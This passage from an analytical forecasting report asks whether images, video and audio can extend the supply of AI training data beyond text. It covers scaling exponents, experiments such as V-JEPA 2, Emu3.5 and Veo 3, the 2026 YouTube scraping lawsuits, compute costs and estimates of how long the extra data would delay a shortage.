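A single model has only one size, so it can't follow both rules at once. The mismatch is easier to see with data expressed in terms of model size. If N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, then D ∝ N^(b/a), which gives N^1.13 for text and N^1.70 for images. The number of image tokens needed for each text token therefore grows as

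N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57

Going from 1 billion parameters to 100 billion multiplies the best ratio of image to text tokens by 100^0.57, or about 14, and going to a trillion multiplies it by 1,000^0.57, or about 51. If a model with 1 billion parameters did best with equal amounts of text and images, one with a trillion would need about 51 image tokens for every text token. A developer who couldn't supply that many would have to train on too few images for the model's size, or build a smaller model and give it more text than is optimal.

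The figure of 51 is much less certain than it looks. If the exponent for image data were 0.60 instead of 0.63, the same calculation would give 13. The team reports results at 10²¹ FLOP, where the 20-token rule gives a model of about 3 billion parameters, so a trillion parameters is a long way to extrapolate. The image law also comes from still pictures. Video might need more data because it also contains movement, or each video token might be less useful because frames repeat each other.

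Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap between the exponents for data, which were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. By the same formula, the relative need for images grows about 5-fold by 100 billion parameters and 10-fold by a trillion. But nearly all of the narrowing comes from text, whose exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while the exponent for images hardly changed. That is a poor way to close the gap for a developer who is short of text. The gap may not narrow with other mixture-of-experts designs, since Wu's team found a text exponent of only about 0.35 for its models. Combined with the image exponent from Tong's team, that would make the gap wider than in dense models.

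The architecture also affects how much data a model needs. Tian and colleagues gave a model separate experts for images and text, and it reached the same loss on captions with a tenth of the data.

### When general video beats specialist data

A lower loss on pictures matters only if it comes with better abilities. Tong and colleagues tested one such ability, predicting what a robot will see after it moves. Each training example contained four frames from a robot's camera, a movement written out as text, and the view after the movement. To plan a route to the place shown in a goal picture, the system sampled 120 sequences of eight moves, predicted the views along each, and averaged the five sequences whose final view looked most like the goal. The researchers compared the planned path with the one the real robot took.

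The experiment began with a model trained on 50 billion tokens of this navigation data. Another 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved the plans moderately. The same amount of ordinary unlabeled video, most of it without robots, improved them more than anything else tested. Text and captioned images also helped.

Repetition may be part of the explanation. More ordinary video gave the model new scenes, but robot navigation datasets are small. At 256 tokens a frame, 50 billion tokens is nearly 200 million frames, so the model had probably seen the same navigation footage many times before the researchers added more of it.

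In a second test, they held the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. The results stopped improving at about 1%, or 2 billion tokens. The team concludes that the model learns to predict the visible world from general training and needs specialist data only to connect that ability to the task. But the rest of the mixture wasn't entirely general, because it included web videos labelled with descriptions of the actions in them, which would also have taught the model how an action changes a scene. The test also compared plans with recorded routes and didn't involve driving a robot.

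Questions about images gave a similar result. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or text all did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone. The benefit therefore seems to come from variety rather than from video in particular.

### How much another million videos adds

To find out whether adding more video keeps improving a model, researchers have to vary the amount of video while holding the rest of the training constant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) came close to this. The model follows the approach proposed by LeCun, a co-author, in which training hides parts of a video clip and the model predicts an abstract representation of what is missing. The largest version has a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube.

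The team then froze the model and trained a small classifier on top of it for each of six recognition tasks, such as telling apart hand gestures, types of dive, or objects in photographs. Starting from a smaller model that averaged 84.2%, they made four changes in turn:

| Change | Gain in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| From 2 million to 22 million videos | 1.0 points |
| From 300 million to 1 billion parameters | 1.5 points |
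| From 90,000 to 252,000 training steps | 0.8 points |
| Longer clips at higher resolution | 0.7 points |

Training on eleven times as many videos removed about 6% of the errors. The models trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison measures the value of more varied footage, not more training. The extra variety helped more with recognizing objects and scenes than with recognizing movement.

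Choosing the videos carefully helped more. The largest source was a collection of about 1.4 million hours of YouTube video. When Assran's team kept only the scenes that resembled a few standard research datasets, average accuracy was 1.4 points higher than with the whole collection. Those datasets included training data for some of the test tasks, so the selection favoured the tests. Still, a forecaster who counts hours of video will overstate what they add, because many of those hours lower accuracy by taking up training steps that could go to more useful video.

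Hwang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on 64 billion tokens of YouTube frames, or roughly 155,000 hours of footage, and tested it on video and images as well as text. Its average score rose from 49.7% to 52.6% on four video tests and from 48.7% to 53.8% on ten image tests. All of this improvement came in the first 30% of the training, about 19 billion tokens, after which the averages moved by less than half a point.

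The largest single gain, 8.2 points, was on reading charts, which rarely appear in YouTube clips. The model may therefore have been learning how to work with visual tokens more than learning about the world, and that could well finish early. The gains also seem to depend on looking ahead, because a version that learned to caption the current frame gained almost nothing on the image tests, while a version that learned to caption the next frame gained about as much as the version that predicted visual tokens. This model was small, and a larger one might keep improving for longer.

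### Anticipating what happens next

Video should teach anticipation better than any other ability, because it shows what happens next. A standard test uses 100 hours of cooking filmed from the cook's point of view. The model gets a clip that ends one second before an action starts and makes five predictions of the action, such as "wash sink". The score is how often the correct action is among the five, averaged over the types of action.

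The best earlier system, built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6%. V-JEPA 2 scored 32.7% with 300 million parameters, 38.0% with a billion, and 39.7% with a billion at higher resolution. Assran and colleagues say that performance improves linearly with model size. They don't give a similar set of scores for different amounts of video.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction*, raised the score to 45.5% with another billion-parameter model. It predicts a representation of the whole next frame from the frames before it, instead of filling in hidden parts of a clip. They report that the method improves with more data and larger models. An earlier paper with the same main title (2025) had already trained a model in a similar way on 2.4 million hours of video.

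The higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better grasp of how events unfold. The test also scores verbs and nouns separately:

| Model | Verb | Noun | Whole action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model system | 55.6% | 54.2% | 27.6% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 63.6% | 57.1% | 39.7% |
| Yao and colleagues | 65.7% | 67.6% | 45.5% |

The new model is 2.1 points better than V-JEPA 2 at naming the action and 10.5 points better at naming the object. Its prediction targets came from an image model that was already good at identifying objects, which may account for most of the gain. The two models also trained on different videos, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from predicting forwards.

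### Training mostly on frames and transcripts

The largest openly documented attempt to build a general model from video is *Emu3.5* (2025), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The model has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, 55% of which came from 63 million internet videos totaling 6.8 million hours.

The developers split each video into scenes and kept on average one frame every 3.7 seconds. They transcribed the speech with Whisper and placed the words between the frames in order of time. The model learned to predict the next token, whether it came from a frame or the transcript. They removed videos of people talking to the camera, where the frames add little. In the second stage of training, they also removed near-identical frames and used a language model to discard poor transcripts.

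Through the first 10 trillion tokens of Emu3.5's training, loss fell steadily on nine held-out sets of images, text and mixtures of the two, so the model was still learning something from video at this scale. But the loss curves don't separate the effect of the video frames from the effects of the transcripts, the captioned images or the 2 to 3 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Emu3.5 also didn't learn language from video. Its developers started from Alibaba's finished Qwen3 language model, although *More Than Seeing* cites Emu3.5 as an example of native multimodal training.

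They compared the result with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a general image generator, on four tasks that require a series of pictures with text. ChatGPT judged which answer was better:

| Task | Emu3.5 preferred | Tie | Gemini preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an illustrated story | 49.2% | 10.3% | 40.5% |
| Showing how to do something step by step | 51.5% | 9.5% | 39.0% |
| Exploring an imagined place | 65.5% | 0.0% | 34.5% |
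| Showing a robot arm completing a task | 67.1% | 2.4% | 30.5% |

Emu3.5 had the larger lead on the two tasks where a scene has to stay consistent as the viewpoint or the objects move, as one would expect if video had taught it how scenes change. But its developers also trained it afterwards on examples of all four tasks, including 14 billion tokens of robot manipulation, and Google's model was probably not built for those tasks. In the robot task, the model drew pictures of the steps instead of controlling a robot, and ChatGPT judged whether the pictures looked right.

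### Video generators as problem-solvers

Companies train commercial video generators on large amounts of video to produce realistic clips. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model also picks up general visual skills, as language models picked up translation and arithmetic from predicting text. They gave Google's Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, let it generate an eight-second video, and checked whether the video contained the solution. To solve a maze, for example, the model had to show a red circle sliding along the path to a green one without crossing a wall.

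Veo 3 was tested on 62 kinds of task, and at least sometimes it could outline objects, remove a background, show which of two things floats, or roll a burrito. Seven tasks had numerical scores. Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier. On tracing edges in photographs, its best of ten attempts scored 0.77, while a specialized program scores 0.90.

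Wiedemer and colleagues argue that video models are following the path of language models, mainly because Veo 3 can do so many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. They take its improvement over Veo 2 as a sign of rapid progress. But the comparison can't show that more video caused the improvement, since the two models may also differ in size and training method. The evaluation also allows ten attempts at a task, which is generous when nobody tells the user which attempt is correct.

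Some of the reasoning may not come from the video model. Google's service has a language model rewrite each instruction before the video model receives it, and Wiedemer's team thinks the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone. When they gave it the mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones but worse on nine-by-nine ones.

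*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 12 categories of reasoning and reached a more cautious conclusion. It found some potential, but Veo 3 often failed when the object in question was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Both papers are more than a year old and may understate what current generators can do.

### From watching people to moving a robot arm

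Robotics has a much worse shortage of data than language does, because someone usually has to operate a robot to record what it does. Video of people is plentiful, and it shows how objects behave when someone grasps, pushes or drops them, but it doesn't record the commands that would make a robot do the same.

Assran and colleagues therefore kept V-JEPA 2 as it was after training on a million hours of video, mostly of human activity, and trained a second network on top of it with 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. This network learned to predict how the scene would change after a given movement of the arm. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, makes the one that should bring the scene closest to the goal, and then plans again.

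They tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, against two alternatives. Octo is a robot model that had learned to imitate over a million recorded robot movements, and the team trained it further on the full collection from which the 62 hours came. Cosmos is Nvidia's video generator, which had trained on 20 million hours of video before the team adapted it to the robot. All three worked in the second laboratory, with ten attempts at each task:

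| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Averaged over both laboratories, V-JEPA 2 moved the cup successfully 80% of the time and the box 65%, while Octo succeeded 15% and 10% of the time. V-JEPA 2 also received pictures of the intermediate steps for these tasks, which may be why it did better at them than at grasping alone.

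Cosmos was trained on up to 20 times as much video as V-JEPA 2 and did far worse. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it considered only a tenth as many possibilities. Cosmos has to generate the scene in detail, including the parts that make no difference to the task. What a model learns to predict, and how quickly it can predict it, evidently matters more than how much video it was trained on.

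These results are good evidence that a developer can get useful control from a small amount of robot data. They are weaker evidence that the human video made the difference, because the team didn't report results for the same system trained without it, or with a tenth of it. The setup also made the task easier, since someone had to supply goal pictures and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked. To forecast how more human video would affect robots' performance, we would want to measure one controller's success rate as the amount of video grows and the robot data stays the same.

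### Robot control without special video training

General-purpose language models have become fairly good at controlling robots, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

The test is hard to compare with the work on robot arms, because a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects difficult to handle. But it weakens the argument that progress in robotics depends on a new kind of model trained mainly on video. A model that can reason about a task, write code and correct its mistakes may need only a modest understanding of the scene. The test doesn't prove that visual data is unnecessary, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much image or video data went into GPT-6.2 Astra,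 and its models have accepted images for years.

Other evidence also suggests that visual ability depends heavily on language. Tian and colleagues combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with vision encoders of many sizes. The loss on captions fell steadily as the language model grew, but enlarging the encoder helped less and less, until the size of the language model became the limit. Captions are text, so this measure favours the language model, but many uses of visual models also involve answering in words.

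A forecaster can't assume that visual data caused visual scores to rise, because better language models, reinforcement learning and larger models would also raise them.

### Which abilities to expect visual data to improve

I expect more images and video to improve abilities that depend on how things look and move, such as generating pictures and video, recognizing actions, anticipating the next few seconds of a scene and predicting how a view changes when the camera moves. The loss on images still falls with more data, and people seldom write down these visual details.

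Even for these abilities, the forecast shouldn't rise in proportion to the hours of video. In the experiments by Assran's team, a larger model and better-chosen footage each helped more than an elevenfold increase in the number of videos. The kind of training also matters. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that learning to describe images made a model much better at generating them, while learning to generate images from captions neither helped nor harmed its understanding of them. So data collected to improve an image generator may not help a model read diagrams.

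For questions about ordinary images and documents, I expect raw video to bring a quick early gain and then little more, as Hwang's team found. Its value for robotics is harder to predict. Video can probably reduce the amount of robot data that a developer needs, since 62 hours of it were enough for simple tasks with one type of arm. But video can't replace that data entirely, because it contains no record of motor commands, force or touch. Tasks with many steps are also difficult because V-JEPA 2's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

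I don't expect visual data to help much with factual knowledge, mathematics or programming, or with text prediction in general, where the substitution rate for pixels is close to zero. Planning and following routes described in words are possible exceptions, given the gains that *More Than Seeing* measured. I would therefore give extra video very little weight in a forecast of scores on mostly written tests, but a good deal more in a forecast of household robots or video generation.

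## What can be collected, and what it costs to train on

Most public video is on platforms whose owners forbid outsiders to download it, and training on an hour of it can take about 80 times as much compute as training on its transcript. Google owns YouTube, so its main constraint is compute. Other companies also face lawsuits over how they got the recordings. In 2026, US judges let several of these suits proceed without deciding whether the companies had broken the law.

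### What YouTube allows

In April 2024 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, told Bloomberg that training OpenAI's video generator Sora on YouTube videos would be a "clear violation" of the site's terms. According to The Star's *YouTube says OpenAI training Sora with its videos would break the rules* (2024), he had no firsthand knowledge of whether OpenAI had done so. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4* quotes him as saying that the terms don't allow people to download "transcripts or video bits", so a company that downloads only the transcripts also breaks them. In MediaPost's *YouTube CEO Warns OpenAI Against Using Its Data*, Mohan explained that outsiders may collect video titles, channel names and creators' names because search engines need them.

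Google's agreements with creators let it train on some YouTube videos. Other companies depend on creators to opt in through a setting that YouTube introduced in December 2024 and that is off by default. Most people never change a default setting, so this probably opens only a small part of the site to them.

### Lawsuits over how companies got the recordings

Creators and record companies have sued under section 1201(a) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it illegal to bypass technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. If the technology only prevents copying, the Act bans trade in tools for bypassing it but not their use, according to *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The suits therefore depend on whether YouTube's protections control access or only copying.

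This claim has two advantages over an ordinary copyright claim. In its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026), ByteDance accepts that the section may protect unregistered works, which include most YouTube videos. It also objects that the claim would prevent it from arguing fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. If ByteDance is right, AI companies could win the argument over fair use and still lose these cases.

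YouTube hides the address of each media file behind a "rolling cipher", gives out addresses that soon expire, and blocks or challenges visitors who request too many files. ByteDance argues that none of this controls access, since anyone can watch the videos for free. It compares the cipher to a lock on a cinema's projection booth, which stops people from taking the reel but not from seeing the film. HotHardware's *Apple Defends Scraping YouTube Videos For AI Training In Copyright Case* reports a similar argument from Apple about videos that need "No password. No payment. No lock. No key".

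Judges have so far been more persuaded by the comparison with DVDs. Earlier courts treated DVD encryption as an access control because a disc plays only on licensed players, even though its buyer is entitled to watch the film. ByteDance replies that DVD encryption scrambles the film itself, while YouTube's cipher hides only the file's address. The judge in the case against the music generator Udio left open whether that distinction matters until there is more evidence about how the cipher works.

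These are the main rulings of 2026 on companies that allegedly took training data from YouTube. Each let the circumvention claim continue:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Who sued |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Udio | Record companies |
| 21 May | Udio | Independent artists |
| 18 August | Suno | Record companies |
| 19 August | Snap | YouTube creators |
| 20 August | Suno | Independent artists |
| 2 October | ByteDance | YouTube creators |
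| 9 October | Apple | YouTube creators |
| Reported 2 November | Runway | YouTube creators |

The judge in ByteDance's case found it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections (Atkins, 2026, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). The ruling on Runway also concerns only what the creators alleged (Lidgett, 2026, *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so eight rulings in their favour are weaker evidence about the final outcome than they may seem. In Suno's case, for example, the court has yet to decide whether the download program Suno used bypasses the cipher at all.

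Similar suits against Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon were still pending in October, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*. A hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit against it is set for 17 December 2026, according to Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each download counted as a separate act, the damages for downloading a million videos could total between $200 million and $2.5 billion.

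Companies that use public research datasets can still be accused of scraping. *Content Creators Claim Snap Wrongfully 'Scrapes' Content From YouTube to Train AI* describes a complaint alleging that Snap used two such datasets, HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M. These contain information about millions of YouTube videos, and the creators say Snap used a download program and changing network addresses to get the videos themselves.

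### Fair use and licenses

Whether training on recordings without permission is fair use remains undecided in the United States. Suno's case may settle it first, because the company doesn't dispute the basic facts. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admits taking training audio from YouTube and building its models from millions of recordings. Suno argues that any copying happened out of public view and served to make a new product. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the record companies' second suit until it rules on fair use in the first (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026).

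The first suit covers 560 recordings and the second 60,202. US law caps damages for willful infringement at $150,000 per work, so the second suit raises the theoretical maximum from $84 million to about $9 billion. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* gives nearly the same total for an earlier attempt to add recordings to the first suit.

A Munich court ruled against Suno, finding that two of the company's models had memorized six well-known songs and could reproduce them from simple prompts, and that Germany's exception for text and data mining didn't cover this. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* reports that the court also applied US law to training in the United States and rejected fair use. Judges in two American cases had accepted training as fair use, but the court distinguished those cases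 because the models involved had not substantially reproduced their training data for users. By that reasoning, a language model that learns from transcripts and rarely repeats them would be in a stronger position than a music generator, though its developer could still be liable for how it obtained the recordings.

Film studios are also suing. In May 2026 a judge let Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery and Universal continue a copyright suit against Chinese AI companies (Lidgett, 2026, *AI Firms Can't Shake Disney, WB's Copyright Suit*).

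Licensing is furthest along in music. Universal and Warner settled with Udio in late 2025 and licensed their recordings to it. The licensing body Merlin and the publisher Kobalt followed in 2026, and in June the National Music Publishers' Association announced an industry-wide deal with Udio. Sony is the only major record company still suing Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*.

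A developer can license much of the world's popular music from a few large companies, but YouTube's videos belong to millions of people, most of whom own too little to be worth a separate negotiation. Collections with a single owner are easier to license but much smaller. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used about 350 million captioned images from the stock photo company Shutterstock. At 256 tokens each, they come to about 90 billion tokens, 0.3% as many as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

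### Who gains from unequal access

Google gains the most. It already has the files, so it doesn't have to get past YouTube's protections, and it can offer contracts to creators who already depend on it for income. Each ruling against a competitor makes that advantage more valuable. Meta and ByteDance also own large video platforms, but creators accuse both of taking videos from YouTube. If they did, they evidently thought YouTube had something their own platforms lacked.

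Companies that downloaded large collections before the lawsuits may also benefit, unless a court makes them delete the data or the models trained on it. University researchers and small start-ups are in the worst position because they can't afford licenses or lawsuits. A forecaster should therefore estimate the supply of video separately for each developer. Google may be able to use nearly all of YouTube, while a cautious start-up may be limited to openly licensed videos, such as the 470,000 hours in the Common Pile.

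### How much is left after filtering

Developers discard much of the video they collect. To train Stable Video Diffusion, a video generator from 2023, Blattmann and colleagues began with about 577 million clips and kept 152 million, about a quarter. Even if only the same share of YouTube were usable, 600 million hours would remain. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, that is about 550 trillion tokens, more than all the text on the indexed web.

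The right share to discard depends on what the model is for, so one project's discard rate can't simply be applied to another. Blattmann's team removed clips with little movement and clips with a lot of on-screen text, since neither helps a model generate realistic motion. For a language model, that text may be the most useful part of the picture, judging by the gains from training on page images. Frames and transcripts also need separate discard rates, because the videos of people talking to the camera that Emu3.5's developers removed may have some of the best transcripts.

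AI-generated video makes newer uploads less useful. A model that learns from generated clips how objects move will also learn the generator's mistakes. If a synthetic voice reads a script that a language model wrote, even an accurate transcript adds no human writing. Generated clips are also hard to filter out, because they resemble real footage more closely as generators improve.

If YouTube had 2.4 billion hours of video before 2025 and people uploaded 500 hours a minute in 2025 and 2026, those two years would add about 530 million hours, or 18% of the total. A developer could limit the damage by dropping everything from those years and would still keep more than four-fifths of the site. The larger effect is on growth, because forecasters can't assume that each new year of uploads will add as much human footage as the last.

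### The compute cost of an hour of video

With one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, an hour of video comes to

3,600 seconds × 256 tokens = 921,600 tokens

An hour of continuous speech gives about 11,250 tokens of transcript, so the frames take 82 times as many tokens. For a model of the same size, they also take 82 times as much training compute under C = 6ND.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI reports that Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 GPUs, using about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that speed, training the same model on an hour of video would take one GPU about an hour and a half, while training it on the transcript would take just over a minute. Training on all the video on YouTube would occupy the 16,000 GPUs for about 26 years, compared with four months for transcripts of the whole site.

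Video also fills up the model's context, the stretch of data it can process at once. The models in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* had a context of 4,096 tokens. That fits 16 seconds of video at one frame per second, or nearly 22 minutes of transcribed speech. A longer context fits more video, but the computation needed to relate tokens to each other grows faster than the number of tokens, and C = 6ND doesn't include that computation.

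Developers can reduce the compute needed to train on video by taking fewer frames or using fewer tokens for each. The table compares several choices. The figures for Emu3.5 and Hwang and colleagues are their video tokens divided by their hours of footage, assuming they used each video once.

| Treatment of the video | Tokens per hour | Multiple of the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 24 frames a second, 256 tokens each | 22 million | 2,000 |
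| Emu3.5, one frame every 3.7 seconds | 1.05 million | 93 |
| One frame a second, 256 tokens each | 920,000 | 82 |
| Hwang and colleagues, one frame every 5 seconds | 410,000 | 37 |
| One frame a second, 32 tokens each | 115,000 | 10 |
| One frame every 5 seconds, 32 tokens each | 23,000 | 2 |

Emu3.5's developers chose detail over motion, using a low frame rate but more than 1,000 tokens per frame. As a result, video takes at least as many tokens as it would at one small frame per second.

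A lower frame rate loses movement, and at one frame every five seconds a video is little more than a set of photographs. Using fewer tokens per frame loses fine detail, such as equations on a whiteboard. Removing near-identical frames loses less than sampling at a fixed interval, because it cuts the most frames from scenes where nothing happens.

### When a developer would still choose video

Suppose a developer has run out of new text but has compute to spare. Transcripts come first, since they are cheap and their tokens are text. The frames of an hour of video would match its transcript in value for text prediction at a substitution rate of

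11,250 ÷ 921,600 ≈ 0.012

The experiments on images are too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.012 from zero. Even at that rate, the developer would need 82 times the compute for the same gain.

At a substitution rate of 0.012, repeating the text is a better use of that compute than video until about the 68th repeat, according to the formula that Muennighoff's team fitted. The methods that Kim and colleagues tested also use spare compute instead of new data, and their gains are much better established than any gain in text prediction from video. To improve text prediction alone, a developer would choose video only after exhausting these methods, or if new experiments showed a clearly positive substitution rate.

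The choice is easier for a developer who wants a model that can generate video, follow events on a camera or guide a robot, because the visual abilities justify the compute even if language doesn't improve. Such a developer probably shouldn't wait for text to run out before adding visual data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* varied when training first included images, and found that models given images late relied too much on what they had learned from language and improved less at vision.

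Some videos could be worth training on for language too, especially lectures and software tutorials with a lot of writing on screen. A lecture with 40 slides needs only 40 frames, which come to about 41,000 tokens at 1,024 tokens each. That is less than four times as many tokens as the transcript, and the frames include equations and diagrams that the speaker never puts into words.

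## Combining the estimates into a forecast

If images, audio and video tripled the supply of usable data, developers would run out about 15 months later than with text alone, assuming that training sets grow 2.4-fold a year and that a non-text token is worth as much as a text token. Using the average value that experiments have measured for non-text tokens so far, the delay is only a few weeks, nearly all of it due to transcripts. There is better evidence for model-generated text than for pixels as a source of extra training data, though the most relevant experiments are small.

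### From stocks to months

The forecast starts with the stock of good text, T, which is about 100 trillion tokens. To this a forecaster adds the usable transcripts, R, and the non-text tokens, M, multiplied by their substitution rate, s. Dividing the total by T gives the factor by which the supply grows:

k = (T + R + sM) / T

Developers can repeat other data as well as text, so repetition multiplies every term by about the same amount and cancels out.

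If training sets grow by a factor of g each year, the extra data postpones the shortage by the time they take to grow k-fold:

delay in years = ln k / ln g

For example, suppose transcripts add 6 trillion tokens to 100 trillion tokens of text, and there are 200 trillion non-text tokens with a substitution rate of 0.1. The total is 100 + 6 + 20 = 126 trillion, so k is 1.26. At 2.4-fold annual growth, the delay is 0.26 years, or about three months.

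The table treats each addition separately. It also shows the delay if training sets double each year, the rate that fourfold annual growth in compute implies. The last two rows use a suggestion in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* that multimodal data might increase the public stock tenfold or more.

| Addition to the text | k | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at 2-fold growth | Increase in largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
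| Transcripts worth 6% of the text | 1.06 | 24 days | 1 month | 1.1-fold |
| Twice as many non-text tokens as text, s = 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 months | 3 months | 1.4-fold |
| Twice as many non-text tokens as text, s = 1 | 3 | 15 months | 19 months | 9-fold |
| Nine times as many non-text tokens as text, s = 0.1 | 1.9 | 9 months | 11 months | 3.6-fold |
| Nine times as many non-text tokens as text, s = 1 | 10 | 2.6 years | 3.3 years | 100-fold |

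Increasing the supply tenfold moves the median date only from 2028 to 2030 or 2031, still within the published interval of 2026 to 2032.

The formula leaves out the stock's growth of about 7% a year. Including it lengthens the delay by 8% if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, and by a quarter if they grow only 1.4-fold a year, as the disclosed ones have. At that slower rate, tripling the supply would produce a delay of about four years.

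The best estimate of the substitution rate for ordinary images is about zero, so only the first row applies. Scanned books could add more. If developers could get all 21 trillion tokens of the world's books and hadn't used any yet, the books would add about two and a half months at the faster rate, as much as the second row.

### The same forecast in compute

Under the 20-token rule, the compute for the largest compute-optimal run grows with the square of the data, so three times the data allows nine times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a ninefold increase takes 19 months, which matches the delay the table gives for 2-fold growth.

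A low substitution rate also increases the compute a run needs. In the table's second row, the model processes three times as many tokens to get the benefit of 1.2 times as much text. If the model is also 1.2 times as large to match, the run takes 3.6 times the compute of the text-only run. Training that larger model on 1.2 times as much real text would take 1.44 times the compute.

Epoch AI's range for the largest run that data would allow by 2030, 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, comes from the same rule. Before rounding, the data interval behind it is about 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, and the low end works out as

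6 × (4.5 × 10¹⁴)² ÷ 20 ≈ 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grew fivefold a year, training runs would reach the low end of the range in three years and the high end in eight.

The high end combines the generous assumptions described earlier: two quadrillion tokens of text, twice as much visual data, a doubling of both by 2030, and ten epochs on the fifth of the data left after filtering. Without visual data, the total falls from 24 quadrillion tokens to 8 quadrillion, which would still allow a run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is a hundred times what Epoch AI expects to be feasible given limits on power and chips, so visual data makes no practical difference at the high end. At the low end, data would be a tighter limit than power and chips, but visual data would still add little because the low end assumes that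 an image is worth very few text tokens.

If the stock of text is close to Epoch AI's central estimate, video, audio and images might matter a little. That estimate is 500 trillion tokens, with five epochs of training making up for the four-fifths of the text that filters remove. Epoch AI expects the stock to grow by half by 2030, to 750 trillion tokens, which would allow a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible would need about 9% more tokens. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* gives a lower figure of about 10²⁹ FLOP, which needs only 580 trillion tokens. If developers overtrain fivefold, however, a run of that size needs 1,300 trillion tokens, and other data would have to supply about 40% of them.

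A small error in the substitution rate can also have a large effect, because there are so many visual tokens. At 256 tokens each, 20 trillion images and seconds of video come to about 5,100 trillion tokens, ten times the raw text of the indexed web. A rate of just 0.01 would add 10% to the supply, more than all the transcripts. A rate of 0.19, the highest value implied by the experiments with blank images, would nearly triple the supply. But a compute-optimal run on all of that data would take roughly 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than ten times what Epoch AI thinks feasible by 2030. Compute would therefore keep developers from using most of the visual stock this decade, even if the rate were that high.

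### Text written by models

Models can already generate more text than people could be hired to write at a reasonable price. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. They calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words a year, and that their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

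In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated text, usually called synthetic data, makes a model better. They deliberately limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text and had a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. They then trained 300-million-parameter models on the originals and rewrites together, and measured loss on ordinary web text.

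The best model trained on the originals alone had a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of each document lowered the loss to 3.41, which would otherwise have taken 1.48 times as much real text. The gain seemed to level off at that point. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long document, with the original at the end, raised the factor to 1.64. The best method split each document into pieces and inserted a generated explanation of how each piece followed from the text before it, which raised the factor to 1.80.

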